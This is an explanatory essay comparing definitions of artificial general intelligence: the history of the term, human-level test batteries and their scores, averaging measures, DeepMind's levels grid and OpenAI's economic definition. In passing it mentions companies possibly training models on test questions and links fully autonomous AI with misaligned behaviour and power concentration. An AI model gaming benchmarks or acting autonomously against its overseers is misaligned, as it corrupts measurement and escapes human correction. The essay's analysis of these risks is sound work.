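# Defining artificial general intelligence: human-level, capability-based and self-improvement definitions compared

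## What the term AGI means and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad rather than narrow ability. Researchers disagree about how broad and how strong that ability has to be. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes the term as having several closely related meanings and no precise definition that the field accepts. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, gives the common definition as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. METR itself uses a stricter definition, AI that automates most non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or be imminent, but whether that is true depends a good deal on the definition.

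### Narrow and general AI

A narrow AI system does one task or a few related tasks. Stockfish, a chess program, beats every human player but can do nothing else. A general system handles a wide range of tasks, including some that its makers didn't specifically design it to do. The usual example is a large language model, a program that has learned to predict the next word from an enormous amount of text. The same model can translate a letter, write computer code and summarise a contract.

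Generality is independent of level of ability, as George Musser (2026) shows with two examples in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but extremely narrow. The first large language models could attempt almost anything a user could put into words, although they were barely articulate.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, built a classification on the same idea. They define performance as how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. In their grid Stockfish is superhuman and narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 is general but on the lowest rung, which they call "emerging". (They file calculator software under "No AI", so the calculator illustrates the distinction and is not an example of narrow AI in their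 scheme.)

Their grid has only two columns, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead set out five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they criticised the two-column scheme for treating generality as all or nothing, and based their own levels on the breadth of tasks a system masters. Their criticism seems right. No real system, human beings included, is good at every kind of problem. If generality comes in degrees, there is no natural line at which a system becomes "general", and whoever defines AGI has to draw one.

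Level of ability is also hard to define, because one system can be superhuman at some tasks and below human level at others, a profile researchers call jagged. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI assistance substantially improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. In February 2026 Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, described leading systems that could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. The particular failures change from one generation of models to the next, but whoever writes a definition must still decide whether great strength in mathematics can make up for a weakness elsewhere. It can if the definition uses an average over tasks, but not if it sets a minimum for every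 task.

### Origins of the term

The goal of building machines with general intelligence is older than the term AGI. When John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, he had in mind machines that could think, learn and reason as people do. The problem proved much harder than he expected. In the 1970s and 1980s, mainstream research turned to special-purpose systems, as Wang (2007) describes in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates.

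The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's (1997) *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where he argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would destabilise military confrontations between roughly equal powers. He defined this AI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could do the work of a human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Morris and colleagues read this as partly a definition by inner workings, because it compares the systems' complexity with the brain's. Gubrud softened that element by adding that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, and that what matters is whether they can replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

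Gubrud also doubted that machines would ever pause at the human level. He thought AI would develop in varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". He discussed the possibility that AI systems with human-equivalent reasoning would work as engineers to improve themselves, an idea the statistician I. J. Good had proposed in the 1960s. The three ideas on which later definitions would divide all appear within a few paragraphs of the first text to use the term: comparison with people, range of tasks and self-improvement.

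Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. The term spread because of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was editing a book in the early 2000s on attempts to build broadly capable machines. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew would cause offence, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel liked that the name echoed the "g factor", the general factor of intelligence that IQ tests are meant to measure. He learned of the paper only some years later.

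Accounts of the coinage differ. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001, while Goertzel dates it to around 2002. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) credits the term jointly to Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss, another contributor to the book. Goertzel's account, which credits Legg, is probably the safest, since he is declining credit that many people would like to give him. Sources also disagree on whether the book was published in 2005, 2006 or 2007.

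For some years, AGI was the label of a small group outside the mainstream. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he learned at a 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, how many AI researchers had such ambitions but kept quiet about them for fear of their reputations. Wang puts attendance at around 40. The participants had no common definition of AGI or plan for building it, but they agreed that intelligence should be studied as a whole. To many of them, "AGI" was the original "AI" with a letter added to distinguish it from problem-specific work. A yearly conference began in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Goertzel deliberately kept the conferences open to every technical approach. A loose term suited that purpose because a stricter one would have excluded some of the people he hoped to attract.

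Companies then adopted the term while it was still loosely defined. An article carried by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes Demis Hassabis, who went on to lead DeepMind, hesitating mid-sentence on a San Francisco stage in August 2010 before saying that he wanted to build "AGI". OpenAI's 2018 charter made AGI the company's mission and defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to *agi (disambiguation)*, in the newsletter jasmi.news, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI" because he finds "AGI" too religious and too close to science fiction.

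Wider use has made the term even less precise. Wang complains that many people now equate AGI with large language models. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many who use the term today mean something far above human ability, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul.

### Strong AI, superintelligence and transformative AI

The question about consciousness belongs to an older term, "strong AI". Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, used it for the thesis that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", and used "weak AI" for the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind. Searle, a philosopher, rejected the strong thesis. His best-known argument against it is the Chinese room, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* traces to the claims that brains cause minds and that manipulating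 symbols by formal rules is not enough to give them meaning. Someone who accepts this can still expect AGI, since a machine might do all the desk work a person can do without understanding any of it. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition partly because scientists have no agreed method for detecting it in a machine. Confusingly, some writers use "strong AI" as a synonym for AGI, as AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, points out.

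The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. A system could match most adults in every domain, and so count as AGI on many definitions, but still fall far short of superintelligence. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point," and some researchers expect the interval between AGI and superintelligence to be short.

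Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term "transformative AI" in his work on philanthropy, defines it by its effect, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His definition, which jasmi.news quotes, deliberately allows for systems that lack many human abilities. A set of narrow systems that remade medicine and energy could therefore be transformative without any of them being AGI. Conversely, a general system that went unused for legal or commercial reasons would change very little.

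### Three families of definition

Definitions of AGI fall into three broad families. Human-level definitions depend on whether a system is as able as a person. One example is Legg and Goertzel's popular formula, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Capability-based definitions depend on what a system can do or learn, whether or not it resembles a person. Goertzel's book partly took this approach, describing AGI as systems that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and can learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were built. Self-improvement definitions depend on whether an AI system can build its successor. Their central idea is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, which in turn develops still better AI.

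The three families of definitions overlap. The scale that Morris and colleagues propose grades capability, but it defines its levels by comparison with human performance. A "competent" system, for example, must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work and to outperforming humans in the same phrase. Self-improvement is itself a capability, since it depends on being able to design and test AI systems. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) combines the two in a capability scale whose "AGI" level requires sustained, autonomous self-improvement across a range of tests.

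Definitions can also be grouped by what they count as an achievement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) does this and identifies five kinds of measurement, including task performance, economic substitution and efficiency in learning new skills, plus a sceptical position that involves no measurement. Two "human-level" definitions can therefore fall into different groups if one measures finished work and the other measures how quickly a system learns. This makes it safer to compare definitions by what an observer would have to measure than by their wording.

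### Two jobs for a definition

Aguilera Briones draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who described replacing a defective everyday concept with a more precise one suited to a particular purpose. Following this approach, one can ask what a definition of AGI has to do instead of what AGI really means. The two most important practical uses of a definition are explaining AGI to people outside the field and forecasting when it will arrive.

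Explaining AGI to the public requires a definition that people understand correctly without training. The term doesn't help much. Goertzel himself criticizes all three of its words and calls "intelligence" rather poorly defined. News reports often use a short definition, such as AI that is better than humans at cognitive tasks, but jasmi.news asks whether that means some humans or all of them.

The term "human-level" doesn't specify a comparator, the person or group against whom one measures the system. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed reference point and so cannot serve as a definition. This objection doesn't rule out every human-level definition, because an author can name the comparator. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary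 education. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who already have the skill in question, so for writing English they count only fluent, literate English speakers. The choice of comparator has large effects. A system that writes better than most adults with a secondary education may still write worse than most professional authors, and a listener who hears only "human-level" can't tell which group the speaker means.

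Forecasting needs a definition that lets observers agree on whether the event has happened. This requires operationalisation, which means turning a vague concept into something people can observe or measure. The most famous attempt is Alan Turing's, which in 1950 replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a human judge exchanges text with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Researchers today more often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An operationalisation can still fail, because observers may agree on the result but disagree about whether it has anything to do with general intelligence. Language models now pass some versions of Turing's game, for example, but Morris and colleagues observe that in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool.

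Without an agreed measure of AGI, the same evidence supports opposite conclusions. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against each of his groups of definitions using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under the performance-based group but not under three others, and the result for the economic group was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, so the exact tally deserves little weight. Still, the differing results are a reason to compare forecasts carefully, since two people who both predict "AGI by 2030" may be predicting different events.

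The two jobs can conflict. Burnell and colleagues propose scoring a system on ten cognitive faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and reporting what share of their human sample it beats on each. Observers could check whether a system meets a threshold set on these scores, but few newcomers would remember such a definition after a conversation. "As able as a person" is easy to remember, but a forecaster using it must decide which person, at which tasks, and under what conditions.

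## Definitions that compare AI with a person

The main argument for defining AGI by comparison with people is that people are the only known example of general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) starts from this point. Psychologists have studied that example for more than a century. The comparison also sets a standard for how well a system must perform, which a list of tasks alone does not. It is easy to understand without training, because most people have a fair sense of what an adult can do, whereas very few know what a score of 85% on a benchmark means.

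### Turing's and Nilsson's tests

The best-known early test of this kind is the imitation game, which Turing proposed in 1950. He adapted it from a party game in which an interrogator reads typed answers and tries to tell a man from a woman. In Turing's version, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person and may ask about anything, so the game can test a wide range of abilities. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the two correctly after five minutes of questions.

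Turing's imitation game tests resemblance to a person, which isn't quite the same as ability. Turing saw that a machine could be identified by its accuracy at arithmetic, and he suggested that it make deliberate mistakes. Later human-level definitions mostly drop the requirement of resemblance and allow a machine to outperform people.

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the game with an "employment test". A system passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson argued for "educable" systems that could learn "any of the thousands of jobs that humans can perform", rather than systems that start with every skill (quoted in *AI AGI definitions timeline*). The test compares the machine with a different competent employee for each job, so no single person could pass.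 It also includes physical jobs such as nursing and roofing, which most current definitions leave out.

Researchers have proposed many other tests since. In Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says none of them is satisfactory. She is particularly unimpressed by the idea of a test that a machine would pass by going on the internet and working out how to make a million dollars.

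### From the typical adult to the best expert

Today's human-level definitions differ mainly in whom they compare AI with. At the low end, *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a running tally by the commentator Alan Thompson, uses the average (median) person, although Thompson also requires the ability to act in the physical world. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* names two higher levels: a "human-competitive" system performs a broad range of tasks as well as a typical professional, and an "expert-competitive" one performs them as well as an expert. METR also puts AGI at the expert level. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sets an even higher standard with "top-expert-dominating AI", which outdoes the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

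These levels are far apart. In medicine, a typical adult knows that chest pain is an emergency, and a well-educated one can probably explain what a heart attack is. A family doctor can diagnose the common causes of chest pain, and a leading cardiologist can also recognise the rare ones. Greenblatt's level requires a system to be better than that cardiologist, the best tax lawyer and the best chip designer.

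Different writers therefore use the same word for very different machines. Thompson uses "superintelligence" for a machine that performs like an expert in almost any field, which is close to what METR calls AGI. Keep the Future Human notes that "AGI" in recent literature often means the combined ability of a large group of top experts, which no individual has. It reserves "superintelligence" for anything beyond that.

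Even the lowest standard, matching the median person, is demanding if a system has to meet it in every area. If ten abilities were independent of one another, a person's chance of being at or above the median on all of them would be (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is larger, but many people would still fall below the median on at least one.

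### Ten domains and an AGI score

Hendrycks and 32 co-authors have made the most detailed attempt to turn the comparison with a person into a measurement. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the tests. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities.

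Hendrycks and colleagues use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC) to decide which abilities to test. The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method in which researchers give many tests to many people, see which scores rise and fall together, and infer a smaller number of underlying abilities. CHC arranges these abilities in three layers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning, at the bottom. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow CHC, openly or implicitly. The theory has critics within psychology, whose work they cite but don't discuss.

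Hendrycks and colleagues did not use all of CHC theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares their domains with McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities and counts six physical or sensory abilities that they left out, including smell and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or moving parts. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also takes its domains from CHC, but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its measure of generality, so a program without a body could score no more than 50%.

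Hendrycks and colleagues use ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100. They give reasoning no extra weight because they doubt that reasoning tests are good predictors of a machine's performance on other tests, as they are for people.

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities, most worth 1 or 2 points. Some of the tests come directly from psychology. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player works out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. A system earns its point by making fewer than 15 errors. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the player completes a pattern of shapes. There is a picture version and a verbal version, and on each a system earns no points below the 50th percentile of people, 1 point from the 50th to the 90th, and 2 points from the 90th upwards.

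Other tests are AI benchmarks or school exams. For full marks in science, a system needs the top grade in two of three Advanced Placement subjects (physics, chemistry and biology), which American pupils take late in secondary school. The tests of long-term memory needed more adaptation, because a language model can process the whole text of a conversation at once and answer questions about it without using long-term memory. In one test, the examiner gives the system a 3,000-word story, then 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks about the plot in a new session.

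"A Definition of AGI", published in October 2025, reported a score of 27% for GPT-4, a 2023 model, and 57% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August. A score of 100% would mean AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | Examples of what the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
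| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, creating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
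| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, simple sums, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The largest gains were in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain that these models are "frozen" after training, so they learn nothing lasting from their users and start each session afresh.

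The scores are for systems from 2023 and 2025, and full scores for newer models do not seem to exist. The website from Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 figures in November 2026.

### The averaging problem

Very different systems can have the same average score. A system that scores 57 in all ten domains is mediocre in every domain, while one that scores 95 in six domains and 0 in the other four is excellent in most and incapable in the rest. Both average 57, because (6 × 95 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 57.

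The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, differs between the two systems. It is still 57 for the first system but 0 for the second, because one zero makes the whole product zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the ordinary average is the wrong measure for this reason. It lets strength in one faculty make up for the absence of another, whereas human faculties depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory. Fourati wants to measure "coherence", by which he means adequate ability in every domain. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

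M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores, written as fractions of full marks. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and for very large negative values of p only the lowest score matters. Fourati doesn't pick a single value. He takes the average of M(p) over the range from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. (He worked from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total in the table.)

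GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean 0. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one-millionth, which gives a geometric mean of 16%. This number depends heavily on the replacement, since one-thousandth would have given about 31% and one-billionth about 8%. The 24% changes less, because much of it comes from values of p at which the replacement hardly matters. But a single domain still has a very large effect on it. By the same formula, a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage would get only about 38%.

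Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning, on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things, and later results have weakened it further. *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 85% on the same benchmark. A model that stored no memories could not score close to 85% on Fourati's measure, however good it was at puzzles.

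Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded much of this point. They write that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. The objection also applies less to their definition than to their progress scores, because a system can reach 100% only with full marks in every domain, and at that point every kind of average gives the same result. The choice of average matters for describing partial progress and for any definition that sets the threshold below 100%. With a threshold of 95%, for example, a system could qualify while missing half the points in one domain.

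### Which adult, with which tools

Aguilera Briones praises the definition for stating its comparator precisely, but the pass marks correspond to different levels of human ability. A system has to match the average well-educated person for speed, but reach the 90th percentile for full marks on Raven's matrices. The top grade in an Advanced Placement exam often corresponds to about the 80th percentile of the pupils who sit it. On SPACE, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, the pass mark is 80%, although people average about 89% on part of it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the tests, rather than simply someone with a college degree. They report no results from people who took the whole set, so nobody knows how many well-educated adults would pass. The tests are in English, and some of the questions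 about culture are specific to the United States.

The rules about tools are harder to defend. The paper rules out outside tools for arithmetic word problems and for both kinds of long-term memory, but allows web search for questions about current affairs. It justifies the restrictions by arguing that AI systems often use a strength to cover up a weakness, which it calls a "capability contortion". For example, a model with no long-term memory can reread a long record of past conversations, and a model that is unsure of a fact can look it up. The paper argues that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, and that looking things up is no substitute for learning from experience.

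*A bad definition of AGI*, a LessWrong essay, objects that the test comes with no explanation of how to tell a workaround from a genuine ability. Many models solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, which uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. The test permits this, and GPT-5 probably did it on some of the questions. The essay also cites the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which wolf-like animals are individually no cleverer than wolves but form packs that think as one person. Similarly, an AI system built from several simple parts might be as intelligent as a person and still fail if the examiners switched off some of the parts.

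The objection is good, but its importance depends on the purpose of the test. It makes sense to remove a model's aids to find out what the model lacks, just as a doctor testing a patient's memory takes away the notebook. But a test of whether a system can do a person's work should allow those aids, because people work with notebooks and search engines too. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out that ChatGPT does have a form of memory, so GPT-5's zero doesn't measure everything the product around it could do.

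How to treat thinking time is a similar question. The speed tests count it against a system, so GPT-5 lost points for often thinking at length about simple tasks, even though it reads, writes and calculates much faster than people. Aguilera Briones points out that the definition also doesn't state whether a system only has to perform well when prompted or must act on its own initiative as well.

### Whether human tests work on machines

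Psychologists give people Raven's matrices, a test of completing patterns, because people who are good at it tend to be good at many other things. That link comes from studies of people and may not hold for machines, so a high score might only show that a system is good at the test.

The matrices provide some evidence of the problem. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models in 2025 did worse than most people on the picture version, but scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a text description of the same problems, which put them ahead of most people. On ARC-AGI, the models' performance dropped sharply when an engineer enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic, a change that a person would hardly have noticed. For the models, these reasoning tests seem to have been partly tests of vision.

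Hendrycks and colleagues don't treat the matrices as a measure of overall intelligence, and they score the picture and text versions separately, so their results can reveal a mismatch of this kind. They keep their own sets of matrices private and recommend rewording other questions, in case a company has trained its model on the test questions. They also define tasks rather than fixed lists of questions, so an examiner can switch to a better test when one appears. These precautions deal fairly well with cheating, but they do less to show that good test results carry over to the rest of a machine's behaviour, which would need separate evidence.

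### Jagged systems

A system with a jagged profile may never be at human level in any ordinary sense. If it has to match a person in every domain, it will pass only when its last weakness disappears, and by then it may be far beyond any person in most other respects. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics when its overall score was 57%. Each domain is worth at most 10 points, so a system that makes new mathematical discoveries gets no more credit for mathematics than one that can solve advanced school problems and some undergraduate ones.

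AI performance can be very uneven even within one profession. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares how long two kinds of software tasks can be, in human working time, before AI systems fail half of them. This length was around 20 times greater for a class of tasks with easily checked results than for METR's standard set. One system could therefore be well ahead of a human programmer on one assignment and well behind on the next, and an average would not accurately describe its performance on either.

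Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, argues that a jagged form of AGI has already arrived, in models that do some cognitive tasks as well as experts but fail at others. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree. They compare intelligence to an engine whose power depends on its worst parts, and they describe the AI systems of 2025 as narrower than well-educated people overall, though far smarter at some tasks. The disagreement is partly about what "general" means. Duraisamy has a strong case if the word refers to the number of things a system can do well, but GPT-5 fell well short if it means having no serious gaps.

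### Use for explanation and forecasting

Few definitions of AGI are easier to explain in one sentence than a human-level one. "As capable as a well-educated adult across the full range of mental abilities" contains no technical terms. Keep the Future Human makes its much higher bar vivid by asking readers to imagine the ten most knowledgeable and competent people they know of combined into one person, who also speaks 100 languages and works for less than the minimum wage. The term "AGI" alone conveys neither standard. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, describes the argument that followed when the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said on a podcast in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved.

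Comparing AI with a person can also lead people to assume that it has other human abilities. They may expect a machine that can solve olympiad problems to remember what they told it yesterday. Percentage scores can mislead people about progress. A score of 57% can make AI seem more than halfway to AGI, although the remaining points may be the hardest to gain and Fourati got 24% from almost the same data.

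For forecasting, the detailed scores are more useful than the one-sentence version because forecasters can consider each gap separately. Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and Hiscott sort the gaps by whether closing them would take ordinary engineering, a standard breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models in 2024, or a change as fundamental as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, the score rose from 38.8% for GPT-4o to 59.7% for GPT-5, and they expect ordinary engineering to continue that kind of progress. They think only long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough. Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will have publicly released a model with an overall score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to Khoja and Hiscott's essay, he wrote that newer models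 had made him more confident in these figures.

His forecast is much easier to check than "AGI by 2030", but someone still has to judge whether it came true. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to grade the same model differently, and leave readers to decide whose grading is reasonable. That may be acceptable for research, but a forecasting question would have to name the grader and fix the tests and the rules about tools in advance.

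In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that differing definitions cause only some of the disagreement among forecasters about when AGI will arrive. People with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still often reach very different conclusions.

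## Definitions based on tasks, economic value and learning ability

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: all tasks, all important tasks, everything people can do, or only the important things people can do. A system that knows no law today but could master it in a week would meet a definition based on learning but not one based on present performance.

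### Graded levels of AGI

The scale that Morris and colleagues built at Google DeepMind treats AGI as a series of grades instead of a single line to cross. They took the idea from the standard levels of driving automation, which made it easier to discuss policy and progress for partly self-driving cars. Morris and colleagues first reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them:

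- A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. A machine need not think as people do.
- It should cover both generality and performance. A chatbot that attempts mathematics but often gets it wrong is general without being good enough.
- It should cover cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical ability adds to a system's generality but isn't a requirement.
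- It should depend on potential, not deployment. A system that could replace workers qualifies even if the law keeps it out of the workplace.
- Tests should use realistic tasks that people value, even if those tasks are harder to score automatically.
- It should describe the path to AGI and not only an endpoint.

The resulting grid has six rows for performance and two columns for generality. The examples date from 2023.

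| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
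| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso", and some summaries still use that name, including the one in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A general system's level is the highest it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were already Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they were Emerging overall.

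The levels are harder to reach than they sound because the comparison is with people who already have the skill. Most adults can write a letter, so the median letter-writer is an ordinary person, but the median person who can interpret a brain scan is a practising specialist. A system that was Competent at most cognitive tasks, including specialist ones, would know far more than any individual.

Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches many older definitions, including Legg's. They place OpenAI's charter definition at the Exceptional level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could attempt so many things. Morris and colleagues place that view at the Emerging level, three levels below OpenAI's definition.

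The scale is much more precise about performance than about generality. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong on the list, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some are compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, because individual people's abilities are uneven too. They also write that a system isn't AGI at a given level if there are tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Read strictly, this means one or two failures would disqualify a system, which doesn't fit well with a required share below 100%.

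"Levels of AGI" puts autonomy on a separate scale, which describes how much of a task people hand over to AI. At level 0 people do everything themselves. At level 1 the AI is a tool, like a translation app that reads a sign. At level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, such as summarising a set of documents. At level 3 it is an equal collaborator, at level 4 it leads the work under human guidance, and at level 5 it acts alone.

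Greater ability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't require it. A hospital could use an Expert-level system only to double-check prescriptions. Separating ability from autonomy is useful because different levels of autonomy carry different risks. Morris and colleagues associate AI used as a tool with loss of skill among its users, and fully autonomous AI with misaligned behaviour and concentration of power.

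In March 2026 another DeepMind team, which included Morris and Legg, specified much of what the grid had left open. Burnell and colleagues propose ten faculties: eight basic ones (perception, generation of output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two that combine them (problem solving and social cognition). Examiners would test a system on private, independently checked tasks, then give people the same tasks under the same conditions and plot the system's percentile for each faculty.

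Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools and give the human participants the same tools, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues restrict outside aids. Burnell and colleagues admit that this can blur the results, because a history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the web. They would report speed alongside the ten faculties, since a system that fixes a bug in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

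Their paper contains only hypothetical profiles, and they say that existing tests cover metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition poorly. They don't call any profile AGI, and they would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. Their percentiles compare a system with secondary-educated adults in general, while those in the earlier grid compare it with people who already have the skill. For any specialist task, "above the 50th percentile" is therefore a lower standard in the 2026 paper than in the grid.

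The names of the levels are easy to misread. "Emerging AGI" includes the ChatGPT of 2023, though the name suggests that AGI has begun to arrive. To be "Competent", a system must match thousands of decent employees in different professions, not just one. A forecaster could use the grid only after someone had fixed the tasks, the pass mark and the human sample. Burnell and colleagues have specified the sample and the kinds of task, so a forecaster who adopted their method would mainly need the finished tests and a threshold.

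### OpenAI's economic definition

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One argument for this approach is that success at paid work is harder to fake than a benchmark score, because employers and customers judge work every day and a company has little reason to keep paying for a system that is good only at tests. Morris and colleagues also credit the definition with focusing on results instead of mechanisms and with suggesting economic value as a measure. The definition resembles Nilsson's employment test of whether a machine could do people's jobs, but it requires the machine to do them better than people.

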